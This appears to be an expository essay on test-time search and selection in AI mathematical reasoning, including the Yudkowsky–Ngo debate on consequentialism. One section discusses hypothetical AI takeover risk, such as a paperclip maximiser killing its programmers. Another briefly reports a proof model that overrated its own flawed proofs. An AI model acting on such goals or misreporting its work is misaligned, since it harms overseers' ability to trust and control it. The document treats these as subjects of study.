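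*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the particle method with best-of-N on 500 competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem for each method and 100 runs of each. The particle method was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. The study used the scorer that Cinquin and colleagues had found unreliable, but a much smaller model to write the solutions, with about 1 billion parameters. That fits the ten-step calculation, in which weaker models gain more from early checks, although the two studies also differ in method and number of samples.

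Golowich and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the method. Ideally, it would draw from the model's own distribution over solutions, restricted to the correct ones. Its distance from this ideal is at most H × √(C/N), where H is the number of steps, N is the number of attempts and C depends on how good the model and the scorer are. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires four times as many attempts for the same guarantee. Any particle method that never looks ahead needs more attempts as solutions get longer, even if its scores are wrong by no more than a fixed factor. In the experiments, though, scores that were worse by the theory's measure often gave more correct answers. They suspect that these scores were harsher and so removed wrong attempts more effectively.

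A particle method does not go back to an earlier point, and the program can't recover an attempt once it has dropped every copy. But discarding attempts is closer to backtracking than it seems. Golowich and colleagues also examine a method that writes a single attempt and sometimes deletes its latest token, and show that its runs correspond mathematically to those of a certain particle method.

Recursive self-aggregation shares information between attempts but doesn't score them. The method in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts with 16 independent solutions. In each round, the model reads four random solutions and writes an improved one. It does this 16 times to produce the next set. After ten rounds, the program returns one solution at random.

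With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single sample scored 43.9% on the 2025 AIME, a vote over 160 samples scored 68.3%, and self-aggregation scored 73.2%. On HMMT, a harder student competition, the scores were 27.2%, 35.0% and 47.6%. Voting did slightly better than self-aggregation on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Venkatraman and colleagues also applied self-aggregation to Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model, on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Its score rose from 37.8% to 59.3%, which was higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think's score, at about a tenth of the cost.

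None of the three features is explicitly present here. Good ideas spread only because the model tends to keep them when it rewrites. On the mathematics tasks, the chance that a set contained at least one correct answer stayed fairly stable from round to round, while the accuracy of individual solutions rose towards that level. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from spreading correct solutions that were already in the set. This isn't tree search on the narrow definition, and it hardly fits the wide one, because no step picks the best candidate.

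*PRISM* (2026) compares several methods that rewrite solutions without scoring them, using the same starting samples, and finds that the share of correct solutions often fluctuates between rounds and sometimes falls. A plain vote over the starting samples was often competitive. PRISM's own method has the model score each solution step by step, copy the better ones and propose revisions. It always accepts a revision that scores higher and sometimes accepts one that scores lower, so that the process doesn't get stuck. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, it reached 90.0% on the 2025 AIME.

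*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tree search while still working with complete proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues first trained a grader to match experts' scores for proofs, which were 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. They then trained a proof writer with the grader's scores as its reward. When asked to produce a proof and judge it in one go, the writer tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws, so they based about a quarter of the reward on honest and accurate self-assessment. The final model both writes and grades proofs, so this is a form of self-selection.

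For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and selects eight reviews of each, preferring reviews that found a fault. The model writes one revised proof for each selected review, which makes 512 new proofs per round. The process stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

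Shao and colleagues call this procedure "High-Compute Search". It moves effort towards promising candidates, and it can return to an earlier point if good older proofs stay in the pool when their revisions are worse. Whether it scores unfinished attempts depends on what "unfinished" means, because each draft is a complete text, but a draft with a gap in its seventh step is not yet a solution. The procedure is a beam search that keeps the 64 best states if each draft counts as a state and each revision as a step, but it isn't tree search if the steps have to be steps of the proof itself.

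The first reading seems better, because it captures what made tree search efficient in the ten-step example. The system finds an error, keeps what was right and repairs the rest. A definition that excluded this because every draft is complete would depend on how the text is laid out. The wide definition covers DeepSeekMath-V2 on either reading.

### Where Deep Think would fall

If the olympiad version revised and combined ideas over time, as Google says of the subscriber version, it did more than basic parallel sampling. The hours it spent on hard problems are weak evidence that it did. Independent samples can all run at once, so drawing more of them needn't take longer. Long running times suggest either very long chains of thought or several rounds of work.

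Revising and combining lines of reasoning would not be enough to make Deep Think tree search. If Gemini only reads several lines of reasoning and writes a better one, Deep Think resembles recursive self-aggregation, and the narrow view is correct that it does not search. But if Gemini uses its critiques to choose which hypotheses to develop further and which to drop, Deep Think resembles DeepSeekMath-V2, and the narrow view is wrong about it unless the steps of a search must be steps of a proof.

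Google's researchers have used tree search around Deep Think. Woodruff and colleagues describe its use on a physics problem about cosmic strings, to search over strategies for deriving a formula. The model proposed a derivation and wrote code to test it numerically, and the system used the errors to correct the model and prune branches that failed. The procedure meets the narrow definition because the scores came from running code and guided what the model tried next, but the loop ran outside Deep Think itself.

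## The view that the strength of the selection matters, not its form

The wide and narrow definitions both classify a system by the steps it carries out. Under a third definition, the steps don't matter, and a system searches to the extent that its outputs hit a target that random outputs would almost never hit. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a position of this kind in September 2021, in a series of written conversations about AI risk with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than he was.

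Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any single point from the dialogue as his main idea, because he chooses his points based on where the other person disagrees. His remarks on search answer Ngo's questions and are not a finished theory.

### Searching for states

Ngo suggested that people might build an AI that understands the world far better than humans do but is much less of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that he saw certain hard problems as "searching for states that get fed into a result function", whose output a second function then scores. He said he would learn something very new about intelligence if those problems turned out to have a different structure.

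The state is whatever the system can choose, the result function gives what follows from that choice, and the scoring function rates the result. In theorem proving with a checker, the state is the text of a proof, the result is the checker's verdict, and an accepted proof gets a high score. For a business plan, the result is whatever happens when someone carries it out. In both cases the task is to find a state that leads to a high score.

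This describes the problem without specifying a method. Yudkowsky usually calls the pattern "consequentialism". He said he had chosen abstract wording because people who learned a precise account of it kept inventing slightly different machinery and concluding that their version didn't count. He compared them to inventors who think an engine can escape the laws of thermodynamics because it differs from the idealised Carnot engine in the textbook. His evidence for the pattern was behavioural. A person who finds food in one environment finds it again in a very different one, so something in the person must in effect be finding movements that end in food.

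### A time machine with no mind

Yudkowsky recalled that he first saw how general the idea was while writing an unpublished story about time travel. History in the story has to be consistent, so events must lead the traveller to go back and cause those same events. The people who built the time machine would have stopped this, and they end up dead. The consistency requirement ruled out the histories in which they lived, without any mind planning their deaths.

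He later told people to imagine a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips, as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would produce more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, whether a mind or a mechanism finds the outputs. He therefore thought the danger came from the search being "strong and effective at all", whatever its details.

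Ngo recognised the idea from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also set different reset probabilities for different outcomes. If the device resets 99% of the histories in which a coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, the odds of tails become 99 to 1.

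The pump samples with a selector. It draws and tests histories until one passes, just as a program might sample proofs until a checker accepts one. Even this imaginary device breaks down if the outcome is too unlikely. The main difference is that the pump retries the world itself, while a language model that samples and selects can retry only texts.

In the essay, a man in a wheelchair uses the pump to get his mother out of a burning building. He makes a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, far from the centre, so a reset is very unlikely.

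Increasing the number of draws strengthens the selection and can change the outcome, even when the procedure and scoring function stay the same. Suppose 1 history in 100 contains a rescuer who carries her to the street, and 1 in 10,000 contains an explosion that throws her further. A device that kept the best of 100 histories would return an explosion about 1% of the time. One that kept the best of 100,000 would return an explosion almost every time.

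### The cat

Ngo pointed out that some impressive cognition doesn't look like search. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, seems to recognise patterns instead of looking for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone, and that other parts of a cat's brain have to find movements that catch a mouse.

Yudkowsky conceded that an observer might not find any search by inspecting the parts of a cat's brain. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure may slightly adjust many of those parts. The adjusted responses that the cat uses next time may each be a simple lookup, with no comparison of options. They all help the cat catch mice because past successes and failures shaped them, and evolution had already shaped the brain that learns this way. In his view, the cat's consequentialism therefore lies partly in its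 history.

A language model that has practised on mathematics problems resembles the cat. Training adjusts its weights after good and bad attempts, and later it may write a correct proof on the first try. Under the wide definition, this isn't search if the model returns the proof unexamined. By the standard of strength it is, because the proof is a very improbable text and the comparison happened in training. By that standard, Google's use of reinforcement learning for Deep Think would matter at least as much as the number of branches Deep Think ran.

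Yudkowsky treated the form of the process as relevant to what a system can do. He said that humans do more explicit searching than cats, and that this is part of why humans have spaceships.

### The work and the system that does it

Ngo then asked why a system that only writes plans for people to read couldn't choose them without pursuing outcomes, as the visual cortex does when it recognises objects. Yudkowsky answered that "the work you're trying to do" is consequentialist, rather than the system doing it. In his view, a plan that works is a path through time to a particular result, even if an unthinking material process produced it.

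Soares restated this in his notes on the conversation, using the example of a plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it, whatever obstacles arise. Such a plan must include ways to notice setbacks and correct for them, including ways to analyse competitors and put pressure on their weak points. That makes it powerful, and possibly alarming, wherever it came from. The plan's parts must also fit together. Someone whose plan is to trade five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, loses an orange for nothing, and a plan full of such steps won't achieve much.

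Yudkowsky thought the danger depends on how hard a system has to work to find a plan that succeeds, not on the plan's length or detail. He joked that he could write a very safe program whose only output was a line telling Ngo to go and save the world. Producing that line doesn't require solving a hard problem, and the line wouldn't help anyone who read it.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post that paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, considers plans apart from any planner. It describes an imaginary list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources would conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them. On this argument, the difficulty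 is in finding a good plan on the list, regardless of who is looking for it.

### Ngo's objections

Ngo objected to Yudkowsky's use of the word "search", saying that a central feature of search is considering many possibilities. A poet who writes line by line may think only a few words ahead and weigh a couple of options, yet the finished poem can be highly optimised. Yudkowsky replied that planning is only one way to succeed at search. The reply is consistent, but it confirms that he was using the word in an unusual sense. In ordinary usage, the poet produces an excellent result with very little search, whereas in Yudkowsky's usage the excellent result shows that a search took place somewhere in the poet's thinking, learning or evolutionary past. The two usages differ in a similar way over a single chain of thought that ends in a good proof.

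Ngo's other objection was about goals. A planner might receive a description of a hypothetical situation and return a plan that would work there. It reasons about outcomes, but it seems different from an agent that pursues goals in its own situation. Ngo summed up the difference by defining a consequentialist as a system that has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals.

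Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner was a coherent idea and might be somewhat safer. But he said that if someone gave it a description of the actual world, it would produce plans for the actual world, with no change to its internals. Soares added that describing a plan is not the same as carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real but said the planner was only one line of code away from a system that acts.

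Both have a good point. The planner is equally able to find plans in both uses, so anyone who worries about that capability should worry about the planner too. But nothing happens unless a person or another program supplies the missing line of code, and they can decline to do so.

### Selection and control

When Ngo raised the poem, he mentioned a distinction from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try an option, get a score and try another, and only the option it finally returns matters. A control process follows a single course and steers as it goes. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its path but flies only once. Each turn it makes changes which turns are possible afterwards. *Control vs Selection* contrasts this with someone who finds the same target using a device that can teleport them to any point in space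 and back.

The distinction between selection and control affects how an observer can measure strength. In selection, the options are explicit, so the observer can compare the chosen one with a random one. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to decide which other paths it could have taken, and the measured strength depends on that decision.

Best-of-N is selection, since rejecting a sample wastes only computation. In its basic form, it is a weak kind of selection. Demski notes that a filter, which accepts some options and rejects others in a single pass, can optimise only to a limited extent, while natural selection achieves far more because it repeats. DeepSeekMath-V2 also repeats, revising its best proofs for up to 16 rounds, which gives it an advantage over one-shot sampling.

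A single chain of thought is mostly control, because each token changes the probabilities of those that follow. The model can't delete what it has written, but it can write out an approach, find a flaw and try another. If only the final answer counts, the abandoned approach does no harm beyond using up tokens, so the chain also contains some selection. Demski describes chess programs as a similar mixture. They control the real game, in which every move counts, by selecting among moves they have only simulated. Similarly, a system that submits one proof per olympiad problem is graded only on that proof, however many drafts it compared beforehand.

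Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether control, such as a footballer dribbling a ball, also counted as search. Yudkowsky's next messages were about the time machine and didn't answer directly, but his account of the cat implies that control does count.

Demski was not sure how to distinguish selection from control. He considered defining selection as optimisation in which only the end result matters, and control as optimisation in which every intermediate outcome matters too. Evolution is a counterexample, because he regards it as selection even though its intermediate outcomes are real lives. He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused.

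Ngo returned to the distinction in *On Goal Models* (2026). He wrote that a high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it and must first select among plans. A commenter replied that this was still control in Demski's sense, because the student can carry out only one of the plans.

The reply shows that the classification can depend on the subject matter. When a model picks the best of 200 proofs, every candidate exists in full and the selector can examine each one. With 200 business plans, the model selects among texts, but only one plan will be carried out. How well that plan does depends on the model's predictions, which nobody can check against the results of the other 199 because those plans were never tried.

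### Outcome pumps and consequentialists

In the comments on the published dialogue, a reader tried to separate two ideas that Yudkowsky's remarks seemed to combine. An outcome pump, in the reader's sense, is any system that ends up in the same small set of results from a wide range of starting points. An observer can establish this from the outside. A consequentialist is a system that has, somewhere in its structure or history, a process that forms beliefs, predicts what actions would lead to, and chooses among them by those predictions.

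Any competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. The reader thought the more substantial claim was the converse, that every outcome pump is a consequentialist, and offered fires and black holes as counterexamples. A fire turns many different arrangements of fuel into ash without predicting anything.

Yudkowsky replied that the reader should forget about consequentialists, as the comment had defined them, and think only about powerful outcome pumps. He advised the reader to "understand the work before understanding the engines". He made an exception for the common objection that some human once did a certain kind of work without the dangerous behaviour he expects. To explain such a case, he said, one must look at the particular human engine and its circumstances, which more general outcome pumps won't reproduce.

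The reader wasn't fully convinced. Fires and black holes might still count as outcome pumps, though uninformative ones, because nobody can redirect them to a different outcome. The reader also suspected that physicists got the concept of work from thinking about actual engines. The history supports this, since Sadi Carnot's 1824 founding study of thermodynamics was about steam engines. Understanding what powerful AI systems do may likewise require studying how particular ones work.

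Another difficulty with a definition based on effects is that the observer chooses the description. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that judging a system to be goal-directed indicates only how well a formal model fits it. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

### Can the position be wrong?

Yudkowsky's position makes it less important whether Deep Think performs tree search or even compares candidates, though it doesn't settle either question. If Google disclosed that Deep Think takes a vote, scores unfinished proofs or writes only one long chain of thought, his conclusion would be the same in each case, because the proofs would be equally hard to find. On this view, the absence of a search procedure isn't evidence that capable systems don't search.

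The drawback of this protection is that no discovery about a system's internals could count against the claim, because if the work itself is consequentialist, whatever does the work qualifies by definition. Ngo complained in the dialogue that Yudkowsky deferred too much to "one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky answered that failing to understand an abstraction might feel like that from the inside, which is an answer the other person has no way to contest. A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* objected to this style of reply, in which Yudkowsky has done the necessary homework, the other person hasn't, and he can't pass on what he learned from it.

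The problem came up again when Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion. Ngo observed that people often follow moral rules, such as the instinct not to kill, without seeing them as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that such people still have a consequentialist structure but are not fully aware of it, which turned an apparent counterexample into an instance of his theory. He was aware of the danger of explaining away counterexamples, and contrasted his idea with the habit of blaming capitalism for everything, which can be used to explain any event but not to predict one.

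Thermodynamics shows that a theory can be testable without specifying the machinery. It applies to every engine, and a single working perpetual motion machine would refute it. To be testable, Yudkowsky's account would also need to rule something out. The best candidate in the dialogue is his comparison with cars. Training that produces an excellent driver of red cars will, by default, produce one that can also drive blue cars, because the two tasks have much in common. Similarly, he expected training on hard enough problems to produce abilities that carry over to dangerous problems. This is a prediction about what training tends to produce, so a system that solved very hard problems in several fields, but whose abilities couldn't be redirected to anything else, would count against it. One example wouldn't refute it, since Yudkowsky granted that such systems are possible in principle.

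The prediction is also vague about how hard a task has to be. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. The argument doesn't show where between these tasks the danger begins. Yudkowsky's more specific remarks about theorem proving, including one about the need for an AlphaZero-like outer framework, are easier to compare with the olympiad result.

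Even someone who thinks that only strength matters has a reason to consider form, because with a fixed amount of computation, the form of the search largely determines how strong it can be. In the ten-step proof, for example, checking each step reduced a weak model's work about 500-fold. Learning that a system uses tree search would therefore be evidence about its strength.

Measuring strength also requires a baseline. Demski notes that Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. The usual unit is the bit, and each additional bit halves the target. Suppose that only 1 in 2^1,000 random texts of a given length is a correct proof, and that a trained model writes a correct one in 1 attempt out of 50. Compared with random text, a single sample from the model represents about 994 bits of optimisation. With 50 samples and a perfect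 selector, the chance of returning a correct proof rises from 2% to about 64%. This 32-fold increase adds 5 bits, and even a million samples can add no more than about 20.

Deep Think is an extremely strong search, even if it draws only one sample, when its output is compared with random text, as Yudkowsky's examples suggest. Comparing it with a single sample instead isolates the contribution of the selection, which may be slight. Those 5 bits are still enough to turn a system that nearly always fails on the problem into one that usually solves it.

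## How much of the result comes from choosing among samples

People disagree about whether to credit a gold medal like Deep Think's to search or to training. If the model writes a correct proof nearly every time, selection adds almost nothing. If it writes one correct proof in a thousand attempts, success depends on finding that one. The wide and narrow definitions of search each put both systems in the same category. Only the third view, which is based on how much selection improves on a single sample, distinguishes them.

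### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post Beren Millidge wrote at the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good answer.

In direct optimisation, the system receives a problem x and then compares possible answers to find the y that maximises some score r(x, y). Millidge's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a new tree of possible moves for each decision.

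In amortised optimisation, most of the computation happens during training, which adjusts a function's parameters until it maps many past problems to their successful solutions. The computer then solves a new problem by applying the function, without comparing candidate solutions. The method is called "amortised" because the computation used in training is spread over every later use. Millidge also counts the usual forms of reinforcement learning as amortised if the reward is used only to adjust the model during training.

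With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best answer, while an amortised one would reproduce the distribution of solutions that its training data imply. That distribution may give the best answer a very low probability. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A perfect model of today's internet would write what people today imagine such a book to contain.

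Many strong systems combine a trained network with search. In the Go program AlphaGo, the network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search compares the moves.

Best-of-N also combines the trained model's writing with a comparison among samples, and N sets the balance between them. With N = 1, the output is whatever the model writes. As N grows, the comparison matters more, and in the limit the system returns the highest-scoring text the model could write. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability of each output for any N. If no two texts have the same score, best-of-N returns a text y with probability F(y)^N − G(y)^N, where F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y and G(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

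Suppose the model writes its highest-scoring text once in 1,000 attempts. Then F is 1 and G is 0.999. Best-of-N returns that text 0.1% of the time with one sample, 9.5% with 100, and almost always with 10,000.

Even with unlimited samples, picking the highest-scoring one falls short of ideal direct optimisation. The highest-scoring text may be a wrong proof that the selector overrates. The model also has to be able to write the right text. Many sampling programs discard the least likely tokens at each step, so some texts can never appear. Others are possible but so improbable that no realistic number of samples would produce them.

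### What a perfect selector can add

Let p be the chance that one sample is right. If the samples are independent, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.05 and N = 64, that is 96%. A selector that has to return one of the samples can't be right more often than that.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that scores 5% on an exam may have a 5% chance on every problem, in which case 64 samples would include a correct answer to nearly all of them. But it may solve one problem in twenty every time and the others never, in which case 64 samples add nothing. Selection therefore helps most on problems that the model solves occasionally. When p = 0.95, a perfect selector can add only five percentage points, and when p = 0.0001, 64 samples include a correct answer only 0.6% of the time.

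Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how far selection moves the system's outputs from those of the model alone. To calculate it, statisticians divide each text's probability under best-of-N by its probability in a single sample, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average these logarithms over the texts that best-of-N returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

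Researchers had commonly given this divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 nats for N = 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound and not always the true value. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, selection can move the distribution by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. For long proofs the formula is nearly exact, because the model almost never writes the same text twice.

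Their exact formula also implies that best-of-N can't make any text more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the model would write a proof once in a billion attempts, best-of-64 is still extremely unlikely to produce it.

The third measure suits answers that differ in quality by degree. If quality is normally distributed and the selector judges it perfectly, the best of 100 samples is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it, so the second hundredfold increase in samples improves the result much less than the first. Training that raised the model's average by 2.5 standard deviations would make an ordinary sample as good as the best of 100 was before.

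### Selectors that make mistakes

Suppose a selector accepts 90% of right samples and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted samples at random. With p = 0.05 and N = 64, the model writes about 3 right samples and 61 wrong ones on average. The selector accepts nearly all of the right ones but also about 6 of the wrong ones. The final answer is right only about 32% of the time, although at least one sample is right 96% of the time.

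The table shows how this selector and the other measures change with N. If the selector accepts nothing, the system returns a random sample.

| Samples (N) | At least one right, p = 0.05 | Final answer right, imperfect selector | Upper bound on the shift, in nats | Average best quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 15% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
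| 16 | 56% | 29% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 96% | 32% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 32% | 8.2 | 3.9 |

With the imperfect selector, taking more than about 64 samples doesn't help further, because the accepted right and wrong samples increase in proportion. The selector multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Here that ratio is 90 to 10, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, a 32% chance of a right answer.

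This makes wrongly accepted samples especially harmful to accuracy. A stricter selector that rejected half of the correct samples but accepted only 1% of the wrong ones would give a correct final answer about 65% of the time. Checking each sample several times has a similar effect if the errors are independent. When a model checks its own proofs, the errors often aren't independent, because the model may make the same mistake in every check.

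*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses a range of selectors to separate the two sources of improvement on programming tasks. The weakest accepts every program. Three others reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the strongest runs all the available tests. By the odds rule, a selector that rejected 75% of wrong programs and kept every right one would raise a 5% success rate to only about 17%.

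A selector that scores answers can also become less reliable as N grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from the fact that best-of-N succeeds only if a right answer outscores every wrong one. The average scores of right and wrong answers largely decide this when N is small, but how far the scores spread above those averages decides it when N is large. If the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers, some wrong answer will eventually outscore every right one.

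For normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one when the number of samples, N, reaches about exp(d²/(2s²)). Here d is how much higher right answers score on average, and s is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers. If d is 1, this takes about 7 samples when s is 0.5 and about 3,000 when s is 0.25. The formula is rough, particularly for small N, but it shows how a selector can look reliable in a test with few samples and fail when the system draws far more.

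More samples don't always make selection harder. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini's self-checks became more accurate as the pool grew. In Yano and colleagues' framework, this means the best right answers must have stood out more in larger pools. Even in such cases, Yano and colleagues' theory predicts that an imperfect selector usually improves much more slowly than a perfect one. If scores are normally distributed, its error rate falls roughly as a power of the number of samples, N, while a perfect selector's falls exponentially.

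### Why proofs can't be put to a vote

Voting avoids the need to judge each sample, but it depends on samples matching, and whole proofs almost never do. Voting on their conclusions wouldn't help, because every proof of a given statement ends with that statement.

A system could group the proofs by their main idea and choose one from the largest group. But someone or something would first have to decide which proofs share an idea, and the proofs in the largest group might share a mistake. *Heimdall* (2025), which tests a model that checks solutions, acknowledges that grouping solutions to proof problems is not straightforward. On problems where voting was possible, it was still the least accurate method tested for a given number of solutions, and its accuracy levelled off at 70%.

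Systems that generate several proofs need a way to choose among them. Comparing every pair of 64 proofs takes 2,016 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 63, because each comparison eliminates one proof, but a single bad judgement can eliminate the best one. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) combines a knockout tournament, which narrows the field, with a language model that judges the remaining proofs. In preliminary experiments, this method returned a correct proof half the time, while the baseline without the extra computation returned none.

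The clearest measurement of what such methods add at olympiad level comes from M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe a system in which M3 writes a population of proofs, checks them, repairs them and ranks them. A tournament then picks the proof to submit. Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair* compares the results with those of the same model in one attempt:

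| Exam (maximum 42 points) | M3, one attempt | M3 with MaxProof | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| International olympiad, 2025 | 27 | 35 | 8 |
| US olympiad, 2026 | 26 | 36 | 10 |

A single attempt earned roughly three quarters of the final score on each exam. The rest raised M3 to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. This gain came from both repairs and selection, so these figures don't show how much M3 would have gained by choosing among unrepaired proofs.

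Engineer's Codex attributes the loop's success largely to a deliberately pessimistic checker, which rejects some good proofs to avoid rewarding bad ones. Under the odds rule, this makes sense when the model can write many more proofs. It makes less sense when correct proofs are very rare, since the checker might reject the only one.

MaxProof is clearly a search under the wide definition. Its gain gives an idea of how much selection and repair could have contributed to Deep Think's score on the same exam. Their actual contribution could differ, because Deep Think may have been stronger in a single attempt.

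### Wasted samples and similar samples

Most problems don't need as many samples as a system draws. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets, with up to 128 samples per problem. They tested each model and dataset with three selectors, making 84 combinations: a vote, a scoring model and an ideal selector that always recognises a right answer.

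For each combination, one number of samples gave the highest accuracy across the dataset. Each problem's ratio is the smallest number of samples with which it reached its own highest accuracy, divided by that dataset-wide number. A ratio of 0.25 means that the problem needed only a quarter of the samples that the system drew for it.

The average ratio was below 1 in 79 of the 84 combinations, and below 0.5 in 78 of those. With voting, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged a ratio of 0.06 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The researchers call this the "overscaling curse".

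Problems respond differently to more samples. Some are answered correctly from the first sample, and others stay wrong however many are drawn. On some, accuracy falls towards zero as samples are added, as happens when a vote converges on a popular wrong answer. On others, accuracy rises steadily, and these problems raise the number of samples that works best for the whole dataset. That number is then used for all the other problems too.

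The five exceptions all used the scoring model. In those cases, the number of samples that worked best for the whole dataset was smaller than the number many individual problems needed. One likely explanation is that extra samples gave the scoring model more chances to choose a wrong answer.

The wasted samples mainly add computation. They don't lower the accuracy that selection can reach, and a system can avoid many of them. The same researchers trained a small predictor that uses the model's internal activity to estimate how many samples a problem needs before the model starts writing. It cut running time and memory use by more than half, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. Selection improves results on only some of the problems, even when the system draws the same number of samples for all of them, and this finding matters most for deciding how much credit selection deserves.

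A more basic limit is that the samples may be too alike. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that each sample has an independent chance of success. If 64 samples use only five approaches, and each approach has a 5% chance of always working and otherwise always fails, the chance that at least one sample is right is only 23%.

Training can lead a model to write parallel paths that are nearly the same. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, examined a model trained with reinforcement learning to split its reasoning into parallel paths. They collected 1,156 cases in which the model wrote two paths for the same problem and had GPT-5-mini rate the similarity of each pair. In 61.81% of the pairs, the similarity was at least 0.9 out of 1. In one example, both paths used the same observation about a shape's corners to reach a probability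 of 1/8 and differed only in wording.

Qian and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which the model receives for a correct final answer whether or not the paths differ. Because the same model writes all the paths, training strengthens whichever approach succeeds most reliably, and every path then tends to use it. To counter this, they add a reward for paths that begin differently, but apply it in only two of every ten training steps so that training doesn't favor superficial differences over correct answers. They report better results than earlier methods for training parallel reasoning.

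The similarity figure depends on one language model's judgement, and the paths were parts of a single text, so the figure may not apply to separately drawn samples. Convergence can also help. If training settles on an approach that works 90% of the time, a single sample becomes better than the best of many from a more varied but weaker model. In Millidge's terms, amortised optimisation has then done work that direct optimisation would otherwise have to do for each problem.

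### The olympiad of 2026

Several AI systems reached full marks on the 2026 olympiad problems, and they did so in different ways.

According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), the Chinese company RedNote built a program around a version of its model that generated proofs recursively and used tools to assess and revise them. The olympiad certified its score of 42 out of 42. DataNorth points out that this score belongs to the whole system, not to the model RedNote released to the public, so it can't show how much the model would have achieved alone. RedNote had promised a full technical report but had not published it by 17 August. The Chinese company Huawei also announced full marks, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported.

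OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 in a test described in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool company Cline. Two other AI models graded the proofs blind, and a third settled disagreements. Each model tested received the problem statement and an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution. It could compare several drafts before submitting one, so the score alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol chose among samples.

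Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 provides the best evidence about single attempts. Anthropic asked the model for four independent, rigorous proofs for each of the six problems, without tools or any surrounding program. A proof counted as correct only if all three AI judges agreed, and all 24 met that standard.

Human experts then graded one solution per problem and gave each 7 out of 7, for a total of 42, above the gold-medal threshold of 29. Anthropic had specified in advance that the experts would grade the first of the four solutions in each set, so nothing selected the better attempts. If the experts had graded all four and kept the best mark, even a model that solved each problem half the time would have been credited with about 94% of the problems on average.

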